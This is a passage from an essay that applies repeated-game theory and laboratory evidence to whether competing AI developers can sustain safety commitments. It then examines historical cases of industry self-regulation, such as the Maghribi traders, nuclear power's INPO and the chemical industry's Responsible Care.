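The same problem arises in the AI example. Suppose an alarm sounds in a fraction *p* of rounds in which one developer rushes and a fraction *q* of rounds in which both are careful, and any alarm leads to permanent racing. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *p* − 2*q*). If the alarm catches nine breaches in ten and sounds falsely in one careful round in ten, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.59. If it catches only half the breaches, with the same false-alarm rate, the threshold is 0.77. Even when both developers keep their word, a false alarm will end the bargain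 after ten rounds on average. A shorter punishment would limit this loss but deter rushing less.

People in experiments seem to understand part of this. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, each player's choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. With these errors, 74 percent of play fitted strategies that overlook a first offense or forgive after a while, compared with 47 percent without them. But *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in the laboratory and found that permanent price wars described the results better than temporary ones.

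Cooperation may also depend on whether the two sides see the same evidence. In an experiment where one signal in ten was wrong, 73 percent of experienced players opened by cooperating when both players saw all the signals, compared with 61 percent when each saw only their own. The gap is modest, but the players knew how often the signals were wrong, and rival AI developers may not know how often theirs are.

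### More players, and who does the punishing

More players can raise the threshold. Suppose *n* developers share a market equally while all are careful. A developer that rushes alone takes the whole market, and if all rush, nobody makes a profit. With the whole market worth 1, *T* is 1, *R* is 1/*n* and *P* is 0, so the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*. It is 0.5 for two developers and 0.8 for the five leading American companies. Adding the four Chinese developers named in the first section raises it to 0.89. These figures are probably too high, because a lone rusher would probably take less than the whole market, but a developer with a smaller share of a safe market still has more to gain by rushing.

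A larger group is also more likely to include someone who will not cooperate on any terms. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of being uncooperative in this way, the chance of at least one is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies groups in which some players never cooperate. When players are anonymous and the group is large, cooperation is impossible under a fairly general assumption about how many such players there are. Knowing who is who helps little if the group is very large relative to its members' patience. The group can split into smaller ones, but its members then lose some of the gains from trade.

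The leading AI developers are few and well known, so this theorem does not rule out cooperation among them. But its remedy of forming a smaller group suits them badly, because careful developers in the group would still have to compete with those outside it.

The threat of permanent racing also depends on someone carrying it out. This is partly easy, because once A expects B to rush, A does better by rushing too. But both would gain by forgiving each other and going back to 3 points a round, and a developer that expects forgiveness is no longer deterred. Permanent racing also hurts every careful developer along with the one that broke the agreement.

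A penalty aimed at the culprit avoids this harm but creates another problem. Suppose one of five companies gains 2 points by breaking an agreement, and each of the other four can spend 1 point to take 1 point from it. Two of them could cancel its gain. All four want the breach punished, but each would rather let the others spend the points. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, people in experiments cooperate more when they can pay to punish each other, but they do not earn more on average. Those who cooperate and leave the punishing to others do best.

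Fudenberg and Maskin show how, in theory, punishers can be given a reason to act. They describe a game in which a player has to lose 2 points a round to hold a defector's score to zero. This player could be threatened with punishment for failing to punish, but each such threat has to be backed by a longer punishment than the last. Because players discount the future, extra length eventually stops making a punishment more severe, so the threats can't keep escalating. In their solution for two players, both punish each other for a fixed time and start again if either stops early. With more players, those who punished a defector get a small bonus afterwards.

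The bonus works only if the group can reward some members without rewarding the rest. In another example, three players always get the same payoff, and the folk theorem fails. Restarting a dangerous AI race to punish one company comes close to this case, because the added risk of disaster falls on everyone. Penalties that don't change the level of danger, such as a fine or the loss of a contract, are therefore more credible.

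### What happens in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested whether people behave as the theory predicts by pooling data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factors, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability known to the players, which served as the discount factor. When a game ended, participants began another, usually with a new partner. Some experiments used one-round games for comparison. The table shows the share of participants who cooperated in the first round.

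| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Joint cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |

The threshold matters, and its effect grows as people learn, because cooperation collapses where it cannot be an equilibrium. Where it can be one, only about half of the participants try to cooperate even after 14 games. Two thirds of all the choices come from experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped to run, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

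The averages hide large differences. One experiment used payoffs equivalent to 5, 3 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.75, but a careful player whose partner rushed got the equivalent of −15 instead of 0. Very few people cooperated, even though the threshold is still 0.5 because the formula leaves that payoff out. For a player choosing between grim trigger and always rushing, grim trigger is better if the chance that the partner also plays it is above 20 percent when the payoff for being careful alone is 0, but that chance must be above 80 percent when the payoff is −15.

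Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where people needed little trust in each other to start cooperating. Patience therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which players will cooperate only if they trust each other enough to do so. Reducing what a careful developer loses when a rival cheats may help as much as increasing the penalty for cheating.

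Experience also affects cooperation through the partners people happen to meet. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next game. If the last game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five, that added another six points. Experience also strengthens the effect of the discount factor. For one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent increases cooperation by an estimated 13 points in the first game and 61 points in the fifteenth. For the payoffs in the AI example, the same estimates imply that 43 percent of experienced players would open carefully at a discount factor of 0.5, and 75 percent at 0.9.

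Good character seems to have little to do with why promises hold in repeated dealings. Where cooperation can be an equilibrium, people who are generous in other games do not cooperate more than others, and most people say they want to earn as much as possible in the long run. In one experiment, few people cooperated in what they knew was the last round, even when they knew their partner was cooperating.

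### From students to companies

Most of the participants were students, who played for small sums and knew the payoffs and the chance of another round. In the pooled experiments, they also saw every breach immediately. An AI company knows none of these things for certain. The executives, board members and investors who make its decisions may disagree, and the executive who makes a promise may leave before the company has to keep it. In one of the experiments with changing partners, university staff cooperated less than students, so the cooperation rates may not apply even to adults who aren't students.

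The experiments are better evidence about what raises or lowers cooperation than about how much cooperation to expect from companies. Companies have some advantages over the experimental subjects, such as lawyers, auditors and the freedom to talk. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that free-form chat produced lasting increases in cooperation in one study, while more restricted messages did not.

The effect of experience is harder to apply to AI companies. Participants could play 15 games and learn from the bad ones, but nobody has yet been through a race to superintelligence. The first column of the table may therefore be the most relevant, and there making cooperation an equilibrium raises the cooperation rate only from 34 to 51 percent. But AI companies have dealt with each other for years in the present race, and this may teach them something about each other.

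### When reputation can bind

Fear of how others will respond can hold a developer to its word if these conditions are met well enough together:

- It expects a long future with the same parties and cares about it. A company near bankruptcy may not, and neither may a chief executive who is about to leave.
- Others find out quickly. With the example's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a developer must not be able to gain from a breach for more than six rounds.
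- There are few players, and they can tell who did what.
- Others will carry out the punishment. They are more likely to do so if it costs them little, or if they would lose something themselves by letting the breach pass.
- It has something to lose. If joint restraint is worth 2 points a round instead of 3, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

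## What changes when the race ends in one large prize?

In an endlessly repeated game, a developer that breaks its word will eventually be punished. But if a developer can win the race outright, one that breaks its word and wins may escape punishment, because no punishment is carried out after the race ends.

If any given round has a chance *h* of being the last that matters, a developer's discount factor is multiplied by 1 − *h*. Suppose the factor would otherwise be 0.99, a breach stays hidden for four rounds, and the payoffs are 5, 3 and 1. Restraint then holds only if the overall factor is at least 0.84, so it fails once *h* is above about 15 percent.

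| Rounds in which the defector gains | Highest *h* that supports restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 8 | 7% |

In each row, the developer keeps its word only if it thinks the race will probably still be going when the punishment begins. That expectation may be correct today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that many now expect AGI within a decade. Suppose AGI would decide the race and has an even chance of arriving within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 7 percent a year, so a breach discovered within a year will probably still be punishable. A company that expects its next model to decide the race may not expect the punishment to come in time.

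The calculation so far leaves out the prize. Suppose the race has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. A developer that rushes alone in the final round takes the whole prize, and otherwise the two split it equally. Rushing alone now gains 2 points plus a 10 percent chance of the other half of the prize. The punishment still takes away only 2 points a round, because two developers that both rush still split the prize. Even if a breach is discovered after one round, a developer gains by cheating once the prize is worth more than about 287 points, or nearly 100 rounds of joint care.

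### When the end comes into view

A known last round is worse still. A breach in that round can't be punished later, so in a prisoner's dilemma both developers rush. Since both expect to rush in the last round whatever happens, a breach one round earlier brings no extra punishment, and they rush then too. The same reasoning carries back to the first round, which game theorists call unravelling. It does not happen in an assurance game, where care is the best response to care even in the last round.

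Restraint can break down even if the developers don't know exactly when the race will end. Suppose both expect the finish to be so close from round 20 that neither will hold back, whatever happened before. Restraint in round 19 then can't earn restraint later, so both rush in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

Not knowing when a race will end helps keep participants restrained, so experimenters build this uncertainty into their games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who had AI models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, explain that players never learn the length in advance, so they cannot act on knowing that a round is the last. A real developer may see before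 its rivals do that its next system will be decisive, and it alone would then know that it is in the last round.

### Temptation peaks with the stakes

Rounds also differ in how much is at stake. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models a cartel whose members see how strong demand is before they set their prices. If each of *N* firms earns Π at the cartel's price, a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and gains (*N* − 1)Π, which is unusually large in a boom. The punishment is a permanent return to competitive prices. It costs the firm its future cartel profits, which it expects to be only average because, in this model, a boom today doesn't make a boom tomorrow more likely.

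In the AI example, a developer with a discount factor of 0.8 gains 2 points by breaking its promise in an ordinary round, but loses 2 points in every later round. Those later losses are worth 8 points today. If the payoffs in one round were more than four times as large as usual, cheating in that round would gain more than 8 points, and the developer would do better to break its promise.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a cartel survives booms by lowering its price until cheating is no longer profitable. An AI agreement that adapted in the same way would have its loosest requirements when the stakes were highest, which may also be when its members' systems were most dangerous. The AI race could also be harder to manage than a cartel because business returns to normal after a boom, whereas after a decisive round there may be no future profits left to lose.

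The evidence from real cartels is mixed. In a working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner cite price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. They also cite cement prices, which tended to fall when business was good. Green and Porter, whose theory predicts price wars when demand is weak, drew on the same railroads. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner predict.

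### A race for a prize, step by step

*To regulate or not*, by the computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues, puts speed, safety and a final prize into one model. Two developers race to complete *W* steps, each choosing in every round to be safe or unsafe.

- A safe developer pays a cost *c* and advances one step.
- An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1.
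- The two share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds.
- The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and they split it if they tie.
- A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. One that is unsafe half the time has half that probability.

In the main example, *c* is 1, *b* is 4, *s* is 1.5, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100. The prize is then worth 100 for each step of the race, so the market and the cost of safety hardly matter. Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round, which means that finishing sooner counts as earning more. If two safe developers get 1 each, the payoffs are roughly these:

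| | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3(1 − *r*) | 1.5(1 − *r*) |

Two safe developers each get half the prize. A lone unsafe developer gets the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, so its payoff is 3 times what each safe developer gets. Two unsafe developers each get half the prize at the faster pace, so each payoff is 1.5 times the safe one. The chance of disaster reduces both unsafe payoffs.

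Both developers do better under joint safety than joint unsafety when 1 is greater than 1.5(1 − *r*), which means the risk *r* is above one third. A developer does better by being unsafe alone than under joint safety when 3(1 − *r*) is greater than 1, which means the risk is below two thirds. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between one third and two thirds, and an assurance game when it is above two thirds. Below one third it is Deadlock, since both developers prefer joint unsafety.

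Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers to see which conduct would spread. The developers race in pairs, tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else. Safety prevails if it is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 1 + 0 > 3(1 − *r*) + 1.5(1 − *r*), so the risk, *r*, must be above seven ninths, or about 78 percent.

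| Risk of disaster | Game | Better for both developers | What prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Assurance game | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Assurance game | Safe | Safe |

In the third row, developers would choose safety if they trusted each other to do the same. At a risk of 70 percent, a developer must be at least 82 percent sure that its rival will be safe before safety is its better choice. At a risk of 90 percent, it needs to be only 18 percent sure. With five developers instead of two, unsafe conduct prevails up to a risk of 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

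These thresholds depend on two debatable assumptions. The first is that a prize is worth more the sooner it is won. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, joint safety would be better for both at any risk, and safety would prevail above a risk of 67 percent. The second is that a developer can lose no more in a disaster than it has earned. If a disaster also did the developer that caused it harm equal to 4.5 times the prize, joint safety would be better above a risk of about 3 percent instead of 33. The thresholds do not account for harm to the public. When Han and colleagues let a disaster wipe out the rival's earnings too, the thresholds for a large prize stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has little earnings to lose.

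### Retaliation that comes too late

The model also includes a developer that starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Such reciprocity helps cooperation in most repeated games, but here its effect depends on how far away the prize is. The table gives the risk above which each statement holds, assuming nobody catches developers being unsafe. In the distant case, the race is so long that the prize adds almost nothing to each round's earnings.

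| | Near prize | Distant prize |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety is better for both developers | 33% | 50% |
| Developers that are always safe beat those that are always unsafe | 78% | 64% |
| Reciprocators beat those that are always unsafe | 78% | 25% |

If the prize is distant, a reciprocator loses a little in the first round and then matches its rival for the rest of the race. Between 25 and 50 percent, reciprocity keeps developers acting safely even though they would all earn more by being unsafe, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking there. If the prize is near, reciprocity achieves nothing. The unsafe developer gets half a step ahead in the first round and the reciprocator then matches its speed but never catches up, so the unsafe developer wins the entire prize.

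In a real race, such a small lead might not decide the outcome. If the developer with that lead won three times in four instead of every time, reciprocators would prevail when the risk exceeded 67 percent, given the same payoffs. If the lead gave no advantage, they would prevail above 33 percent, the same level above which both developers do better if both act safely. Reciprocity can therefore restrain developers if those who hold back have time to respond before a rival's lead becomes decisive.

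The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used this model's round payoffs, with a prize of 100 and an average of nine rounds. The theory predicts that strategies that start unsafe do best when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent, and that reciprocators that start safe do best at 90 percent. The 338 participants tended to copy their rivals, but they were no safer at 90 percent than at 60, and their attitudes to risk in a separate test did not predict their choices. The model fits these results better if the developers in it copy success only weakly and often act at random. Its thresholds are therefore a poor guide to the exact risk at which real people would become careful.

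### Punish everyone, or only those who break a pledge?

If reciprocity is too slow, safe developers might also punish unsafe rivals. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), they can slow an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. Suppose a safe developer moves at speed 1 and its unsafe rival at 1.5. If the safe developer gives up 0.3 to reduce the rival's speed by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the safe developer wins.

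Punishment can help even when it greatly slows the punisher. If the punisher also loses 1 unit of speed, it stops, while the unsafe developer continues at 0.5. The unsafe developer still gets the prize, but it takes about three times as long. By the model's formulas, such punishment lowers the risk above which safety prevails from 78 to 60 percent.

Punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little drives out unsafe developers whatever the risk, which does harm when the risk is low. At a risk of 10 percent, two unsafe developers get 1.35 each and two safe ones get 1 each. Punishers still replace the unsafe developers, because they win every race against them, and the whole population ends up with lower payoffs. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only where the risk is high, but early in a technology's life nobody may know the risk.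 Rewards, in which safe developers help each other go faster, do no harm at low risk, but where safety is needed they usually reduce unsafe conduct less than punishment does.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers decide whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before each race, both can pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and only a developer that signs and then cheats is punished. There are five strategies:

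| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe signer | Yes | Is safe if the other signs, unsafe if not; never punishes |
| Punishing signer | Yes | Does the same, but slows down a partner that breaks the pledge |
| False signer | Yes | Is always unsafe |
| Safe non-signer | No | Is always safe |
| Open refuser | No | Is always unsafe, without punishment |

At low risk, open refusers take over, which is the best outcome for the developers. Over a range of higher risks, safety is better for both but does not prevail on its own. Punishing signers take over in the lower part of that range, and safe non-signers take over at risks above that. Unsafe conduct is therefore common where it benefits the developers and much rarer elsewhere. Some false signers survive if punishment does a lot of harm to the punisher and little to the target.

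An outside institution can punish cheats instead. The agreement then doesn't need signers who punish, and who lose payoff that other safe signers keep. The results are similar, but an institution that can slow a cheat by only 0.5 instead of 1 achieves less in the middle range of risk, where safety needs support. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares three regimes. Without sanctions, unsafe conduct prevails throughout this range. Blanket sanctions reduce it there but also suppress it at low risk. Sanctions for broken pledges reduce it in the middle range and leave low-risk development alone.

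Open refusers do worse in the middle range even though nobody punishes them, because signers race unsafely against anyone who has not signed. A refuser therefore gets 1.5(1 − *r*), the payoff when both developers are unsafe, while two honest signers get 1 each. Ignoring the small cost of signing, signing is better whenever the risk *r* is above one third. Ordinary reciprocity fails because a developer learns that its rival is unsafe only after falling behind, whereas a refusal to sign shows this before the race begins.

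### Who could slow a cheat down?

The punishers in the examples above cut an unsafe developer's speed by two thirds from the round after it first cheats. The models also allow punishments that stop the developer altogether. Han, Pereira and colleagues suggest that rivals could punish a developer by reporting misconduct to the authorities and the media, or by refusing to share knowledge. A leading AI company might lose some recruits and customers as a result, but these measures seem unlikely to cut its pace by two thirds. Cutting off its supply of chips might, but its competitors can't order that. A fine wouldn't slow the company down, so the fine would have to grow with the prize to have the same effect.

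Detecting breaches quickly matters just as much. In the models, all participants immediately see what the others have done. If a false pledge stayed hidden until the race ended, the penalty would come too late, and unsafe conduct would again prevail at risks of up to 78 percent. A safety pledge in a short race therefore needs inspections that can expose a breach while others can still overtake the cheat.

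Leaving open refusers alone is defensible only if the developers bear the risks themselves. In the model, a 30 percent chance of disaster falls in the range where both developers are better off being unsafe. The public, which the model leaves out, might disagree. Refusers in the model also stop refusing once they see that signers earn more, and all of them face the same risk. A real developer that put the risk at 20 percent would think it was in a game of Deadlock and go on refusing, even if its rivals put the risk at 60 percent and were right.

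A refuser would do more damage in a larger group. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues study only pairs, where a refusal spoils one race. If five companies made a pledge that took effect only when all of them signed, a single refusal would keep it from taking effect. The rest would then have to choose between racing and binding themselves while a rival stayed free. Pledges with sanctions can hold conditional cooperators together and deter those who would sign and cheat, but they give nobody a way to stop a defector that openly refuses to sign.

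### Is there one decisive prize?

Most models of the race assume that it ends in one large prize, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, includes a term for the second developer's market share, but this share is expected to be about zero. Roussel and colleagues' model is more flexible because the size of the winner's advantage is a variable.

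The assumption that the winner takes the whole prize makes a large difference. If the loser of Han's race kept a quarter of the prize, unsafe conduct would prevail only up to a risk of about 53 percent under the same formulas, instead of 78 percent. The Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits with society, would shrink the prize for every winner alike without giving the loser a share. In this model, that would leave the thresholds unchanged unless the remaining prize was small compared with ordinary profits.

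An AI race could end in one decisive prize if each generation of AI helped to build a better one, because a small lead could then grow quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. The American lead over China has averaged seven months since 2023. At ten times the usual pace, that would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. Some analysts fear that a country with such a lead could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defense that nothing could get through. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a first-mover advantage this large rewards launching an unsafe AI system just to stop the rival from launching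 first.

The race may not end in one large prize. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, which would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. New inventions must also go through procurement and production, which may not speed up as much as research. A different Lowy Institute essay notes that Chinese developers are close enough to follow an American breakthrough, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. An article in Lawfare objects to the race metaphor because it implies a finish line, and sees American superiority in AI as a benefit at the margin. Han and colleagues concede in *To regulate or not* that AGI may require solutions to several problems, each with its own race.

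The prize could also be economic. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, distinguishes an early lead in AGI that brings only temporary gains from one that reinforces itself until the leader dominates. Only the second kind would end the race. With the first, the companies would still have to deal with each other, and their reputations would still matter.

None of these arguments settles the question. Today's close competition is good evidence that no current lead is decisive, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI began to improve itself much faster. Even if the predictions of rapid self-improvement are right, the leader might not be able to turn better software into factories and weapons before others caught up.

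Falsely believing that the race will end in a decisive prize can do much of the damage that a real prize would. A developer that expects the race to end next year will place less value on its reputation, whether or not the race does end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar point about war: even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In September 2026, President Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A rival that takes this literally has less reason to trust an American promise of restraint or to keep its own.

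## When have industries policed themselves successfully?

Some merchants and manufacturers have kept each other honest with little help from the state, while others have promised to and failed. The difference depends partly on who could see a breach, who could punish it, what the offender stood to lose, and what backed the private rule.

### Merchants and their letters

In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, sent goods around the Mediterranean to agents who could easily have stolen them. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders deterred theft by forming a coalition whose members hired agents from within the group, told each other who had cheated and refused to employ those agents again.

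The news traveled by letter. In a review of Greif's later book, Faille describes a letter from Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, to an associate in Egypt who had not paid two of Sumhun's creditors as asked. Sumhun wrote that "my reputation is being ruined," because the creditors had sent complaints all over the Mediterranean.

Traders had a reason to avoid a known cheat even if he had never harmed them. An agent who expects others to shun him has little future business to lose, so a trader would have to pay him more to keep him honest. The coalition's rules also let members cheat a known cheat without damaging their own reputations, so he could not safely hire agents himself.

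Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They say none of the examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Some traders relied on a network of trusted associates, but it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* (2012) that his critics had misrepresented the evidence, in part by citing one legal case 13 times in 16 footnotes. The surviving documents reflect thousands of dealings with agents, but fewer than six court papers may concern disputes over those dealings.

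That number doesn't show how much the courts mattered, since people may settle a dispute because they could take it to court. Both sides agree that reputation restrained the traders, but they disagree about whether it could have done so alone.

### A judge who cannot compel anyone

In a large community, nobody can keep track of how everyone has behaved. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show how a judge with no power to compel anyone could fill the gap. Their example is the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe met in the thirteenth century. The system works in four steps:

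1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If neither has one, they trade. The victim of a cheat can complain to the judge, but only if he paid the fee.
3. The judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, in which case the judge records the debt.
4. Future partners learn of the debt when they ask, and no longer deal honestly with the debtor.

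Suppose the payoffs are again 5 for cheating alone, 3 each for honest dealing and 1 each for mutual cheating. The fee is 0.2 and the damages are 2.5. A cheat gains 2 points over honest dealing and then owes 2.5, so if he pays, he ends up worse off than if he had been honest. If he refuses, he gets 1 point from each later deal instead of 2.8. Paying is better for him if his discount factor is above about 0.58. Traders have a reason to pay the fee and check the record, because they cannot complain otherwise. Each needs to learn only one fact about a new partner instead of a whole history.

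The fairs probably didn't work this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. In a column republished by Naked Capitalism (2015), Ogilvie says the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. The model shows how a trusted record could replace force, but the fairs are poor evidence that this happened.

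### Diamonds and cotton

Diamond dealers often sell on credit, although a buyer could easily hide the stones and disappear. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how members of the New York dealers' club agree to take their disputes to its arbitrators instead of to court. The arbitrators keep a decision private if the loser pays. If he doesn't, the club publicizes his name, including to diamond exchanges in other countries, and it can suspend or expel him. A dealer whom nobody trusts loses his livelihood and often his standing in a close community. The system still has state support, because courts will generally enforce an arbitrator's award.

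This system has since weakened. Richman, in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that dealers trust one another less and have lost confidence in the arbitration. Elsewhere, Richman describes how low-wage workers in India displaced Western merchants and how the diamond company De Beers began selling directly to consumers. A dealer who expects less business from the group has less to fear from expulsion. But such systems don't always weaken. The American cotton trade has had its own arbitrators since the mid-1800s, and Bernstein found that firms comply promptly with their awards, even though the trade has been through years of extreme price swings.

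### Hostages of each other

In all these trades, the victim of a breach usually knows about it and wants to complain, but when a manufacturer neglects safety, the people at risk may not find out until there is an accident.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than 100 interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change.

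The utilities policed themselves because one accident could ruin them all. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power.

The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also gives the companies a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Reddy explains in an essay on AI insurance that a major accident at one plant can oblige every operator to pay an extra premium. If 50 operators had to share a $10 billion bill equally, each would owe $200 million. Pooling by itself could encourage carelessness, because the careless operator pays less of the bill, but it also gives the other 49 a strong reason to monitor that operator's safety.

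INPO gives them a way to do so by monitoring operating data and sending inspectors to the plants. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government's inspectors, describes INPO's as experienced plant operators. Chief executives then have to answer to each other. One told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately." Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

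Government power backs up INPO's self-regulation, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a plant down. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO twice gave the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO is voluntary, but a utility that ignores it risks attention from the NRC, which it must obey.

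Camacho writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since. But major accidents are rare anyway, and the NRC also changed its policies after Three Mile Island, so this record doesn't show how much INPO contributed. Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so much of what it asks for also makes financial sense.

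The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer government inspections. But if utilities obey INPO partly because they fear the NRC, weakening the NRC could also make INPO less effective.

### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

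Members had to keep reducing their waste, but they chose by how much and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had expelled nobody for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often limits how far rivals can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

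King and Lenox tested whether the code worked. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the toxic release reports that facilities had to file with the government for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's releases from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction.

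Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. A code can attract the worst performers because membership makes them look like everyone else. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which compared companies with themselves over time, the difference was not statistically significant, but this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that members improved no faster than non-members, since the evidence doesn't establish that membership made them worse.

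Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, so a member could report impressive progress even if the code had contributed nothing to it.

King and Lenox suggest that the difficulty arose because the chemical companies were trying to protect a shared reputation. A trade association can try to improve its members' reputation without reducing pollution, whereas fishermen who share a fishery have to leave enough fish in the water.

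Later estimates for 1988 to 2001, which correct for companies choosing whether to join, are less favorable to the program on pollution but more favorable on accidents. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent, but it prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

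The industry answered such criticism by saying it had changed the program. In 2002 its spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that outsiders would verify a new set of security rules. From 2005, members had to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

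These results don't prove that certification had no effect, but they are a reason not to rely on audits alone, because an audit can find a failing without making the company fix it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that effective programs have impartial checks and also use pressure from activists or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

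### When does a promise lead to change?

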